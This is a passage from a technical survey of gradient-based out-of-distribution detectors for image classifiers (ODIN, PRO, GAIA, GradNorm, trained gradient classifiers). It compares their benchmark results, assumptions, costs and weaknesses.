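For each OOD set, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images and picked the temperature and step size with the lowest FPR95 on them. As with FOLD, a user may not have such images, but the exact choice often made little difference. For example, settings tuned on random noise gave the DenseNet the same FPR95 on cropped Tiny ImageNet images (4.3%) as settings tuned on those images.

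ODIN's best settings changed when the OOD images were very similar to the training data. For a network trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes, the best temperature was 1,000 and the best step was at least 0.002 when the OOD images came from Tiny ImageNet or the scene collections. When they came from the other 20 CIFAR-100 classes, the best temperature was 1 and the best step was 0.0002. Someone who tunes ODIN on images very different from the training data could therefore choose a step ten times too large for similar ones.

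### A step towards lower confidence

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, move the pixels in the opposite direction. Their method, PRO, assumes that small changes can lower the confidence of an unfamiliar image more easily than that of a familiar one. It can use confidence, entropy or another score S computed from the softmax probabilities:

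1. Compute the score S and its input gradient.
2. Move every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the score: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ε × sign(∇S(xₜ)).
3. Repeat up to seven times, and keep the lowest score along the way.

Keeping the lowest score matters because the network isn't linear. Chen and colleagues found that a large step, which should have lowered the network's confidence, raised it on many OOD images.

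They tested PRO on the benchmark from Zhang and colleagues. The table gives AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Robust" is a network chosen for its resistance to image corruptions, and GEN is a generalised form of entropy.

| Detector | CIFAR-100 as OOD | Tiny ImageNet as OOD | Average of six OOD sets | Average, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 87.2% | 88.9% | 89.8% | 91.6% |
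| ODIN | 82.2% | 83.6% | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| PRO with confidence | 88.2% | 90.0% | 90.1% | 91.6% |
| PRO with GEN | 89.5% | 91.9% | 91.8% | 95.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.7% | 91.6% | 92.2% | 93.3% |

PRO with GEN about matched nearest neighbours on the ordinary network without needing any training data, and it did better on the robust one. Chen and colleagues conclude that robust networks suit the method. However, the 95.0% comes from a single network. On two other robust networks, both ensembles, applying PRO to confidence worsened the average FPR95 by 1.7 and 4.0 points.

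The gains also shrink as the number of classes grows. On a standard ImageNet network, applying PRO to confidence raised AUROC from 76.0% to 76.9% for near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 85.5% for far-OOD images. Chen and colleagues say this is because the same step also shifts the scores of familiar images more when the network has more classes. Like Liang and colleagues, they chose the step size and number of steps using the benchmark's validation data.

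With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, ODIN did worse than plain confidence in this newer benchmark, with an AUROC of 82.2% against 87.2%. Liang and colleagues had found a slight gain on the same pair, from 89.0% to 89.8%. Chen and colleagues think that ODIN raises the confidence of near-OOD images, while familiar images already have high confidence and can gain little. The tuning may also be at fault. With a temperature of 1 and a step of zero, ODIN is identical to plain confidence. The benchmark's tuning images for CIFAR come from Tiny ImageNet, so a search that included those settings should have done about as well as plain confidence on Tiny ImageNet. ODIN instead lost five points, which suggests that the search left those settings out.

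The two methods also rest on assumptions that are hard to reconcile. A step that lowers the score takes the two images that both scored 0.60 to about 0.54 and 0.58, so the one with the larger gradient now looks less ordinary. To first order, ODIN helps when familiar images have the larger gradients, whereas PRO helps when unfamiliar images do.

Part of the conflict may come from how each group measured the effect. Liang and colleagues compared images with equal scores, while Chen and colleagues compared all familiar images with all unfamiliar ones. At T = 1 a confident prediction has a small input gradient, so familiar images may shift less on average simply because they have higher confidence. That can't explain why PRO improves on confidence, so the networks or the effects of taking several steps probably differ too. Measuring the gradients of equally confident images on the same network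 would show which assumption holds for that network.

### Changing the pixels that matter most

*Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) also changes the input, but uses attributions to decide which parts to change. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the method samples random inputs near the original, weighted by how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. Confidence is high if the prediction stays the same across these samples. The weighting saves effort because most random changes to a large image affect pixels that hardly influence the result.

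Jha and colleagues report that the metric is low on OOD data and on images altered to fool the network, where accuracy is also low. It needs no training data, but it measures whether a prediction is stable, not whether the input is familiar. If the airplane from the first section produces features deep inside the region that the network labels "cat", nearby images will get the same label and confidence will be high. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* expects that a system using this metric would also need a separate guard for its environment, and that someone would have to justify the assumption that the attributions are accurate.

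### How a network produces a saliency map

A plain gradient map uses the input gradient of one class's logit. In the two-pixel network, the map for cat is (1, 1) for both the image (2, 1) and the overbright image (20, 10). Both images activate the same ReLU units, and a ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active, so the gradient is the same for both.

GradCAM, a widely used alternative, works on feature maps, which are the grids of activations inside a convolutional network. Each grid, or channel, records where in the image some feature occurs. GradCAM has three steps:

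1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit S with respect to every activation Aᵢⱼᵏ, where k is the channel and i and j give the position.
2. Average these gradients over the W × H positions of each channel to get one weight per channel: wₖ = (1/WH) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵢⱼᵏ.
3. At each position, add up the channels with these weights and replace negative totals with zero: Mᵢⱼ = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵢⱼᵏ).

Suppose two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.25. A position with activations 2 and 1 gets a value of 0.75. A position with activations 0 and 3 has a total of −0.75, and negative totals are set to zero, so its value is zero.

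A ResNet averages its last feature map over all positions to produce its encoding, so all images with the same predicted class have the same gradient at that feature map, as they do at the encoding. Only gradients at earlier feature maps can reveal something unusual about an individual image.

### GAIA

*GAIA* (2023) starts from the observation that saliency maps look sensible for familiar images but messy for unfamiliar ones. It introduces two analytical scores based on the gradients behind the maps. (Other detectors train a network on saliency maps, or follow how attributions drift over a batch.)

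The first score, GAIA-Z, counts gradients that aren't zero. For each channel, it computes the share of positions where the gradient of the predicted class's logit is non-zero. In its experiments, unfamiliar images had far fewer zeros. Suppose one channel of a 4 × 4 feature map has these gradients:

| Row | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0 | 0, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 |
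| 3 | 0, 0.1, 0, 0 | −0.1, 0.1, 0, −0.3 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0.1, 0 |

The familiar image has 3 non-zero gradients out of 16, a share of 0.19, and the unfamiliar one has 11, a share of 0.69. The size of a non-zero gradient makes no difference, so a gradient of 0.001 counts as much as a gradient of 10.

GAIA-Z puts the shares for all channels and layers into one matrix and takes its Frobenius norm, the L2 norm of all the entries. If a second channel has 4 non-zero gradients for the familiar image and 8 for the unfamiliar one, the scores are √(0.1875² + 0.25²) = 0.31 and √(0.6875² + 0.5²) = 0.85. Higher scores indicate more unusual inputs. In *GAIA*'s tests, the Frobenius norm did better than other norms, and clearly so compared with a plain sum, in which many small values from early layers hide the extreme ones.

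The second score, GAIA-A, uses GradCAM's channel averages. It splits the backward pass at the last feature map:

1. Compute the gradient of Σ log pₖ, added up over all classes, with respect to the last feature map, and average it. Apart from a constant factor, this is the gradient of GradNorm's loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the last feature map with respect to an earlier one, and average it over the positions of each channel.
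3. Divide the absolute value of the second average by the square root of the absolute value of the first.
4. Combine the results for all channels and layers with the Frobenius norm.

If the first average is 0.09 and the second is 0.06, the result is 0.06 / √0.09 = 0.2. If the first average is 0.01 instead, the result is 0.06 / √0.01 = 0.6.

The two scores can disagree because positive and negative gradients cancel in an average but not in a count. In the 4 × 4 example, the average gradient is 0.038 for the familiar image and 0.025 for the unfamiliar one, even though the unfamiliar image has the higher count.

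*GAIA* gives theoretical support for only part of this, by proving that a feature has no importance if its gradient is zero everywhere in the analysis. But a ReLU unit can have a zero gradient for one image and still affect the output when its input rises. The proof also doesn't explain why unfamiliar images would have fewer zero gradients, which is an experimental finding.

### Why the better variant differs

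*GAIA* reports the following average FPR95 values. ASH is a detector that modifies activations before computing the output, and WRN40 is a 40-layer network with wide layers.

| Training data | Network | Best detector outside GAIA | GradNorm | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet34 | 26.4% (ASH) | 64.3% | 3.3% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN40 | 37.1% (ODIN) | 74.9% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
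| CIFAR-100 | ResNet34 | 74.5% (ReAct) | 86.3% | 29.1% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN40 | 66.1% (nearest neighbours) | 85.9% | 38.6% | 36.3% |
| ImageNet-1K | BiT-S | 32.2% (ASH) | 54.7% | 52.9% | 37.4% |

The gains on CIFAR are very large, but some competing detectors did unusually badly. GradNorm's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was at least 64%, whereas Huang and colleagues measured 28% with a different network and partly different OOD sets. On ImageNet, GAIA-A clearly beat GradNorm but not ASH.

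GAIA-Z did best with ResNet34 on both CIFAR collections, and GAIA-A did best on ImageNet. With WRN40, GAIA-A had a slight lead on CIFAR-100, so the number of classes can't fully explain the difference. *GAIA* doesn't explain it directly, but the results for each OOD set give some clues.

On ImageNet, GAIA-Z had an FPR95 of 11% on Textures but between 64% and 71% on the other three sets. Its AUROC on iNaturalist was 84%, lower than the 88% for plain confidence. A texture fills the frame with a repeating pattern, so it may activate features at unusually many positions. A photograph of a single plant or animal probably leaves about as many positions inactive as an ordinary ImageNet photograph. If so, counting non-zero gradients detects unfamiliar images that are busier than the training images, but not those with a similar layout.

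GAIA-A also uses the probabilities of all the classes, while GAIA-Z uses only the logit of the predicted class. On ImageNet, the part of GAIA-A that contains the probabilities had an FPR95 of 67% alone, and the inner part had 57%. Combining the two lowered it to 37%, an improvement similar to the one from combining GradNorm's two terms.

Zhang and colleagues class only one OOD set in the CIFAR tests, Tiny ImageNet, as near-OOD, so the averages in the table depend heavily on far-OOD images. GAIA-Z did poorly on Tiny ImageNet. With the WRN40 trained on CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z had an AUROC of 73%, below the 78% of plain confidence, while GAIA-A reached 90%.

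*GAIA* describes both scores as free of hyperparameters, but someone still has to choose the layers. The ImageNet results use only the last of four blocks, which was the best choice on the test sets. Using all four blocks raised the FPR95 from 37% to 42% for GAIA-A and from 53% to 63% for GAIA-Z. The method also performs worse on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Attribution methods are less well developed for these models.

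### Does a saliency map depend on what the network learned?

A saliency map can only show that an input is unfamiliar to a network if the map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this for several kinds of map in two ways:

- *Randomising the weights.* They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compared the maps with the originals. They also randomised single layers separately.
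- *Randomising the labels.* They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Their networks included an ImageNet classifier and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared the maps by eye and with several similarity measures, such as the correlation between the maps' pixel rankings.

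Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but drops negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even after all the weights were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by GradCAM's, also failed.

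Maps made by multiplying the gradient by the input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, although the signs of the values no longer matched those in the original map. The outline came from the image itself, which dominates the product. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector produces similar pictures without using a network.

A saliency map that doesn't depend on the trained weights can't show whether an input is unfamiliar to the network. But a detector built on such a map could still get a high AUROC on a benchmark. For example, handwritten digits have far fewer edges than photographs, so even an edge detector could separate the two. A high AUROC therefore doesn't prove that a saliency detector measures how unfamiliar an input is to the network.

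The tests also weaken the premise that a messy map indicates an unfamiliar image. Adebayo and colleagues found that GradCAM's maps became more disconnected when the network had trained on shuffled labels, even though the images were of the same kind as before. A messy map can therefore result from bad training. An unfamiliar image can also go unnoticed, as with the overbright image in the two-pixel network, which has the same gradient map as (2, 1) and therefore the same GAIA-Z score.

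### Do GAIA's gradients escape this finding?

GAIA uses plain gradients and GradCAM's channel averages, and both kinds of map passed the tests. However, the tests predate GAIA and apply to whole maps, not to GAIA's scores. A map can change completely while its number of non-zero values stays the same.

GAIA-Z is the more doubtful case because it only counts non-zero gradients and ignores their size. If a feature map feeds directly into a ReLU, the gradient is zero wherever the unit is off and usually non-zero wherever it is on. Counting non-zero gradients is then almost the same as counting active units, which needs only a forward pass. Which units are active depends on the image as well as the weights. Adebayo and colleagues showed that, in a one-layer convolutional network, the pattern of active units around a pixel determines its gradient. This pattern is constant across uniform areas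 and changes at edges, so the gradient map resembles an edge detector's output.

Some of GAIA's results suggest that its scores don't only measure edges. On ImageNet, GAIA-Z had an AUROC of 50% with the first block alone and 87% with the last. An edge count should work well in the first block, because a network's first layers typically respond to edges and simple textures. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, GAIA-Z's FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet was 6% with ResNet34 and 53% with WRN40, which would be surprising if the score depended only on the images.

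Neither result isolates the effect of training, because depth and architecture change the gradients even in a network with random weights. Applying Adebayo and colleagues' two procedures to GAIA's scores would test this effect directly. If GAIA-Z still separated CIFAR-10 from Textures in a ResNet34 with random weights, its success would come at least partly from the images and the architecture. If its AUROC fell to about 50%, the score would depend on what the network had learned.

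## How do gradient detectors rank when all are tested alike?

A paper that introduces a detector usually reports that the detector beats others, but its authors chose the network, the OOD images and often the settings. Each choice can change the ranking. On ImageNet, Park and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance scored about the same as plain confidence with a RegNet (AUROC 88.3% and 88.1%) but 13 points below it with a DenseNet. The training data can also change the ranking. For example, ASH had the highest AUROC of 13 established detectors on ImageNet-1K and the lowest on CIFAR-10.

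Groups with no stake in a detector can still rank it differently. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data, *GAIA* reports an AUROC of 92.6% for ODIN and 85.8% for confidence. Chen and colleagues found confidence five points ahead of ODIN on the same pair of datasets. The two groups used different networks and different versions of Tiny ImageNet.

### One architecture, 56 training recipes

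Krumpl and colleagues removed some of these differences by fixing the architecture (ResNet-50) and the training set (ImageNet-1K) and varying only the training recipe. Nearly all their networks belong to four groups:

- *Adversarial training* uses images altered to fool the network.
- *Data augmentation* uses modified copies of the training images.
- *Contrastive and self-supervised learning* teaches the network general features before it learns to classify.
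- *Improved recipes* combine several techniques to raise accuracy.

None of the recipes was designed for OOD detection. The OOD data were the five ImageNet sets from the first section, two sets of simple pictures (handwritten digits and clothing), and synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failure. Detectors with adjustable settings were tuned separately for each network, using both ID and OOD validation images.

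Average detection rises with accuracy up to the standard recipe and falls beyond it, but accuracy itself explains little of either change. The rise comes mainly from adversarial training, where stronger alterations to the training images reduce both accuracy and detection. With no alteration, accuracy was 75.9% and the average AUROC over all detectors and OOD sets was 88.9%. With the strongest alteration of one type, accuracy fell to about 56% and average AUROC to about 74%.

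Among models more accurate than the standard recipe's 76.2%, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was only −0.08. Two of the improved recipes had almost identical accuracy, 80.14% and 80.15%, but average AUROCs of 84.7% and 75.7%. Among the augmentation methods, AugMix and MixUp both reached about 77.6% accuracy, but their AUROCs were 89.7% and 84.1%, so a recipe's effect on the network evidently matters more for detection than the accuracy it achieves.

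Misclassified ID images can't fully explain the rise, because Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall for both correctly classified and misclassified ID images. Misclassified images may still contribute, since they tend to get low confidence and so look like OOD images, and a more accurate network has fewer of them. When confidence was used to detect OOD images, the average AUROC was 91% with correctly classified ID images and 68% with misclassified ones.

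The category of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, the particular pairing of network and detector for 21%, and the detector alone for only 7%. A single ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will do on a given network. SCALE, which reshapes activations before computing energy, had the best average rank, which was only about fifth out of 21.

GradNorm was among the weaker detectors overall. It performed at or near its best on the network trained with the standard recipe, and Krumpl and colleagues suggest that such detectors are over-specialised to the kind of network they were developed on.

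They class ODIN with the scores based on the model's output, such as confidence. Output-based scores generally declined more under the newer recipes than distance-based ones did. This doesn't show how much ODIN itself declined, because some output-based scores, such as GEN, hardly declined.

### Why newer recipes make detection harder

Krumpl and colleagues examined the internals of four of the networks to find out why detection declined. MixUp trains on blends of two images and their labels. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. The TorchVision 2 training recipe uses both, along with label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability to the other classes.

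All three raised accuracy, but each compressed the encodings more than the one before. The encodings varied less and became shorter, and TorchVision 2 had more than a hundred times the standard network's share of activations close to zero. The largest logits also fell into a narrower range, and those of ID and OOD images overlapped more.

The table shows FPR95 for these networks. The first results column averages over all 21 detectors and eight OOD sets, and the other two columns are for iNaturalist.

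| Recipe | Accuracy | All detectors | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 42% | 31% | 17% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 53% | 58% | 40% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 59% | 71% | 59% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 63% | 78% | 89% |

The labels probably cause much of the compression. If a blended image has the target "70% cat, 30% dog", the best prediction is 0.7 for cat, so training pushes the network less toward large logits.

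ReAct's performance drops most under the newer training recipes because it relies on capping unusually large activations. In the standard network, the cap affects OOD images more than ID images because their activations are more erratic, but this difference shrinks under the newer recipes. Performance drops less for detectors that use distances or the way activations vary together, and the same split between detectors appeared on four vision transformers.

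Compression may also hurt GradNorm, because its score includes the norm of the encoding, but Krumpl and colleagues don't make this link. Shrinking every encoding by the same factor wouldn't change the ranking through that term, since every score would shrink equally. For the term to separate ID from OOD inputs less well, the gap between their norms would have to shrink relative to the spread of the norms. The published measurements of encoding length cover only ImageNet images, so they don't show whether this happened.

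### When the encoding norm misleads

GradNorm's closed form explains how it can work on one network and fail on another. The score is the encoding norm times an output term. If only the predicted class has a probability above 1/C, the output term is

2(p − 1/C)

where p is the confidence and C the number of classes. This term ranks images exactly as confidence does, so any difference between GradNorm and confidence must come from the encoding norm.

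Here is an example with ten classes:

| Network | Image | Confidence | Encoding norm | GradNorm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Familiar | 0.9 | 40 | 64 |
| A | Unfamiliar | 0.7 | 30 | 36 |
| B | Familiar | 0.9 | 20 | 32 |
| B | Unfamiliar | 0.7 | 30 | 36 |

Both networks make a more confident prediction for the familiar image. In network A, the familiar image's encoding also has the larger norm, so multiplying by the norm widens the gap between the two scores. In network B, the unfamiliar image's encoding has the larger norm, and GradNorm wrongly ranks that image as the more familiar of the two.

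Something like network B may lie behind GradNorm's poor results in *GAIA*. The table gives average AUROC:

| Training data | Network | Confidence | ODIN | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet34 | 89.48% | 92.63% | 71.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN40 | 89.04% | 91.81% | 64.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet34 | 74.26% | 72.67% | 60.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN40 | 77.09% | 78.36% | 60.71% |
| ImageNet-1K | BiT-S | 79.29% | 82.56% | 86.31% |

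GradNorm scored at least 13 points below confidence in all four CIFAR tests. Its output term alone should have done about as well as confidence, so the encoding norm probably caused the gap. Comparing the encoding norms of CIFAR-10 and OOD images in the ResNet34 would test this.

*GAIA* suggests that GradNorm performs poorly when there are few classes and the network is small. The number of classes can't be the full explanation, because Huang and colleagues got good results from GradNorm with CIFAR-10 on another network.

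*GAIA* proposes a rival detector, so its tests aren't neutral. Its one favourable result for GradNorm isn't independent either, because the ImageNet averages for confidence and GradNorm are identical to those Huang and colleagues published and probably come from their paper.

### ODIN on the shared benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, supplies the same trained networks and data splits to everyone. Park and colleagues tabulated its published results for 13 detectors in 2026. Each AUROC averages the near-OOD and far-OOD sets:

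| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 89.83% | 78.60% | 87.41% | 81.55% | 84.35% |
| ODIN | 86.26% | 79.49% | 87.13% | 83.58% | 84.12% |
| ODIN's place among the 13 | 11th | 7th | 8th | 7th | 10th |

On average, ODIN was no better than the confidence score it was meant to improve, and its FPR95 was clearly worse, at 56.2% against 48.7%. Temperature scaling alone, which leaves the pixels unchanged, averaged 85.2%. ODIN and temperature scaling choose the temperature differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the pixels, but it gives no evidence that doing so helps.

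The search for settings may have limited ODIN's performance. Krumpl and colleagues, who follow OpenOOD's procedure, list the options as temperatures of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and steps of 0.0014 and 0.0028. They don't include a step of zero, which would let the search choose plain confidence. The smallest step is also seven times the one that Liang and colleagues found best for very similar OOD images, if both groups measure pixels on the same scale.

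ODIN may still be useful in combination with other scores. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) ran 28 detectors on OpenOOD, with near-OOD and far-OOD tests for three training sets. The best single detector in each of the six tests used no gradient. But in one of their searches for combinations of up to four detectors, two of the six selected combinations included versions of ODIN.

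One combination, tested on far-OOD images with CIFAR-100 as the training data, used nearest neighbours, two detectors based on feature statistics, and ODIN with ReAct. It reached an AUROC of 90.7%, compared with 86.6% for the best single detector. Novello and colleagues selected the combination on half of the OOD test images and scored it on the other half, so the gain may be smaller on new kinds of image. They don't report the result without ODIN, so it's unclear how much ODIN contributed.

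### What each detector costs

The number of passes through the network determines much of the running time. A backward pass to the pixels takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass, and computing the gradients of all the weights as well takes about twice as much. This gives the following rough costs per image:

| Detector | Passes through the network | Cost in forward passes | Preparation |
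|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, energy | 1 forward | 1 | None |
| GradNorm, closed form | 1 forward | 1 | None |
| FOLD | 1 forward | 1 | Choose α |
| Nearest neighbours | 1 forward | 1, plus a search | Store the training encodings |
| ODIN | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3 | Choose temperature and step |
| PRO with seven steps | 8 forward, 7 backward | 15 | Choose step size and number of steps |
| Projected gradient of the whole network | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3, plus the projection | Compute and store the directions |

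A detector that needs no backward pass can still be slow. Park and colleagues timed detectors on ImageNet-1K using one A100 GPU and batches of 256 images. Nearest neighbours and RMDS, a variant of Mahalanobis distance, were slow both to prepare and to run. The preparation times for the older detectors exclude the search for settings on OOD images, which would add to the time for several of them.

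A backward pass also needs more memory. When running only a forward pass, the computer can discard most of a layer's activations once the following layers have used them. A backward pass needs many of those activations again, so the computer has to store or recompute them.

The memory a gradient needs depends on whether the detector computes it with respect to the weights or the input. For a ResNet-50 at four bytes per number, one image's gradient over all the weights takes up about 100 MB, and separate gradients for a batch of 256 take up about 26 GB. The input gradient of a 224 × 224 colour image takes up 0.6 MB, or about 150 MB for the batch.

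The usual backward pass sums parameter gradients over the whole batch, so the gradient for each image can't be recovered. Input and feature gradients stay separate for each image. *GAIA* counts this as an advantage over GradNorm, ExGrad and Lee and AlRegib's detector, which it describes as limited to one image at a time. That limit applies to the usual code, but GradNorm and last-layer ExGrad can also be computed in closed form for any number of images at once.

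### Which gradient methods are missing?

The shared comparisons cover very few gradient detectors. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors, of which only GradNorm and ODIN use gradients by design, though GradNorm doesn't need them. Park and colleagues' table of established detectors includes ODIN but not GradNorm. Neither comparison covers ExGrad, GradOrth, GradPCA, GROOD, *GAIA*'s two scores or Wu and colleagues' whole-network projections.

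The OpenOOD results for PRO and FOLD come from the methods' own developers. The shared networks and test images make these results easier to compare, but the developers still chose which versions and settings to try.

*GAIA* compares several gradient detectors on ImageNet. Lee and AlRegib's detector, using gradients from random noise in place of the OOD examples its classifier needs, averaged 78.3% AUROC, below GradNorm's 86.3% and above ExGrad's 69.4%. On Textures, however, it beat GradNorm by three points. The averages for GradNorm and ExGrad match those in earlier papers, so the table is at least partly a compilation of published results.

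GradNorm's decline under newer training recipes is therefore weak evidence about detectors that use gradients from earlier layers. GRAM, which examines how activations vary together in many layers, had the second-best average rank across the 56 networks and lost only 1.7 points of AUROC on average relative to the standard recipe. Gradients from many layers might be equally stable, or they might depend on the same activation patterns that MixUp and CutMix disrupt. Testing the whole-network projections and *GAIA*'s scores on those networks would show which.

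## Are trained detector networks better than analytical scores?

Nearly all the detectors so far are analytical, meaning they compute the score with a fixed formula. A learned detector uses a trained network to produce the score, sometimes from the same gradients. Learned detectors usually outperform analytical ones by a wide margin on the kinds of anomaly they were trained on, but on other kinds they can do worse than a formula that uses no example anomalies.

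### What a learned detector trains on

Learned detectors differ mainly in their training data, which also determines what they assume about future anomalies:

- *Ordinary inputs only.* An autoencoder passes an input through a narrow layer and tries to reconstruct it on the other side. A large reconstruction error marks the input as unusual. This assumes that anomalies are harder to reconstruct than ordinary inputs.
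- *Ordinary inputs and sample anomalies.* A classifier learns to separate the two groups. This works if future anomalies resemble the samples.
- *Ordinary inputs and artificial anomalies.* Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025), in *DisCoPatch*, train a classifier to separate real image patches from a generative model's imperfect copies and inventions. The flaws in these fakes, such as missing fine detail, have to resemble the shifts that occur in use.
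- *The main model's errors.* *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a network that takes a self-driving model's saliency maps and predicts its steering error in each frame. The training recordings have to include the kinds of error that will matter later.
- *Outliers in the main model's own training.* Some methods add outliers while the main model is still learning. They too rely on later anomalies resembling the outliers, and they aren't post hoc, because they change the model's weights.

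An autoencoder can be trained on ordinary inputs alone, without any anomalies, but the width of its middle layer is hard to choose. Caetano and colleagues explain that if the layer is too narrow, the autoencoder reconstructs even ordinary inputs badly, and if it is too wide, the autoencoder can copy anything, including anomalies. The best width therefore depends on the anomalies, even though training doesn't use them.

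### A classifier trained on gradient norms

The detector that Lee and AlRegib proposed in 2020 trains on sample anomalies. *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) and the longer *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) test the idea more widely. Both use the confounding label, which marks every class as correct. They compute the squared L2 norm of the gradient for each set of weights, about 60 norms for an 18-layer ResNet, and feed these to a small two-layer network.

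Both papers say that the method needs no hyperparameter tuning, but it does need labelled anomalies to train the small network, which has 40 hidden units and about 2,500 weights. The 2023 paper trains a new detector for every pairing of ordinary and OOD image sets, using four-fifths of each set for training and the rest for testing. Each detector is therefore tested on the same kind of OOD images it was trained on, such as house numbers.

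These are its AUROCs for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| OOD images | Confidence | Mahalanobis | GradNorm | Trained gradient classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93.5% | 97.1% | 59.4% | 99.9% |
| LSUN | 89.9% | 91.7% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| ImageNet | 89.6% | 92.6% | 62.2% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.7% | 89.5% | 58.9% | 85.8% |

The trained classifier detects images of house numbers almost perfectly. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, it does worse than the plain confidence score, even though it trained on thousands of CIFAR-100 images and the score requires no such training. If labelled examples don't help, the gradient norms probably contain too little information to separate such similar images.

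The LSUN and ImageNet rows use corrected versions of the images. With older versions, which probably contain traces of faulty resizing, the trained classifier scored 99.9% and 96.9%. Its scores dropped by about eight points on the corrected images, compared with two for confidence. The classifier may have learned to recognise the resizing, but the scores for Mahalanobis distance dropped about as much as the classifier's, so training may not fully explain the drop.

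The baselines in this comparison aren't fully reliable. The confidence scores for house numbers and for both older sets are identical to two decimals on a ResNet and a DenseNet, so some of them are probably copies.

Training a detector solves one problem with fixed gradient scores, because the detector learns from examples whether larger gradients indicate ordinary or OOD images. GradNorm depends on ordinary images having larger gradients, and its AUROC was only 38% to 42% on a DenseNet trained on house numbers. Reversing the rule would have given 58% to 62%, but nobody could have known to reverse it without some OOD examples.

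This also makes the choice of target label much less important than it is for GradNorm, which depends heavily on its target. In the 2023 paper, replacing the confounding label with the predicted class lowered AUROC only from 99.9% to 99.8% on house numbers and from 96.9% to 95.1% on the older ImageNet images.

The comparison with GradNorm still doesn't isolate the benefit of training, because the two detectors also use different target labels and layers. A fairer baseline would apply a formula to the same 60 norms, much like the layer-wise detector for generative models.

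In *GAIA*'s ImageNet test, the classifier trained on random noise instead of real anomalies and did worse than GradNorm on average. This test comes closest to showing how a trained detector performs without real anomalies to learn from.

### Autoencoders trained on saliency maps

*Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (Ko and Lim, 2021) uses gradients to detect adversarial examples without training on anomalies. Adversarial examples are images that someone has altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. These images look normal to a person, but Ko and Lim expected their saliency maps to look unusual.

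Their main model is a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. The detector works in three steps:

1. For each of the 60,000 training images, compute the input gradient of the predicted class's score and sort the resulting maps by predicted class.
2. Train one autoencoder per class on that class's maps. Each takes in 784 pixel values, reduces them to 64 numbers and expands them again.
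3. For a new image, use the autoencoder for its predicted class, and flag the image if the reconstruction error exceeds that class's threshold.

Ko and Lim tested the detector on images from three attacks that they had not used in training, with the same ten autoencoders for all three. When the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1, the average AUROC was 95.8% for the one-step attack and 99.4% for each of the two multi-step attacks.

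The method ranked first or second in detection accuracy among five detectors. It scored 98.4% on a multi-step attack, where the next best detector scored 97.2%, and 92.3% on the one-step attack, where the best scored 95.1%. The figures for the other four detectors come from an earlier benchmark, so the test conditions may have differed.

The reconstruction error may partly measure how large the map is, not how unusual its pattern is. If the score is a softmax probability, its gradient shrinks as the prediction becomes more certain. In the two-pixel network, the map for cat is (0, 0.21) for the image (2, 1) and (0, 0.48) for the less certain image (2, 0.2). Both maps have the same pattern, but if an autoencoder fails to reconstruct the same fraction of each, its squared error is about five times larger for the second.

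The autoencoders' design could add to this effect. They end in a ReLU, which can't output negative numbers, but input gradients can be negative. Unless Ko and Lim rescaled the maps first, the reconstruction error would include the full size of every negative entry. Comparing the detector with the plain norm of the map would show how much the autoencoders contribute.

ThirdEye, a detector for self-driving cars, can score a driving model's attention maps either by their average pixel value or by an autoencoder's reconstruction error, according to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). Testing both versions on the same drives directly compares an analytical score with a learned one.

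### Familiar anomalies and new ones

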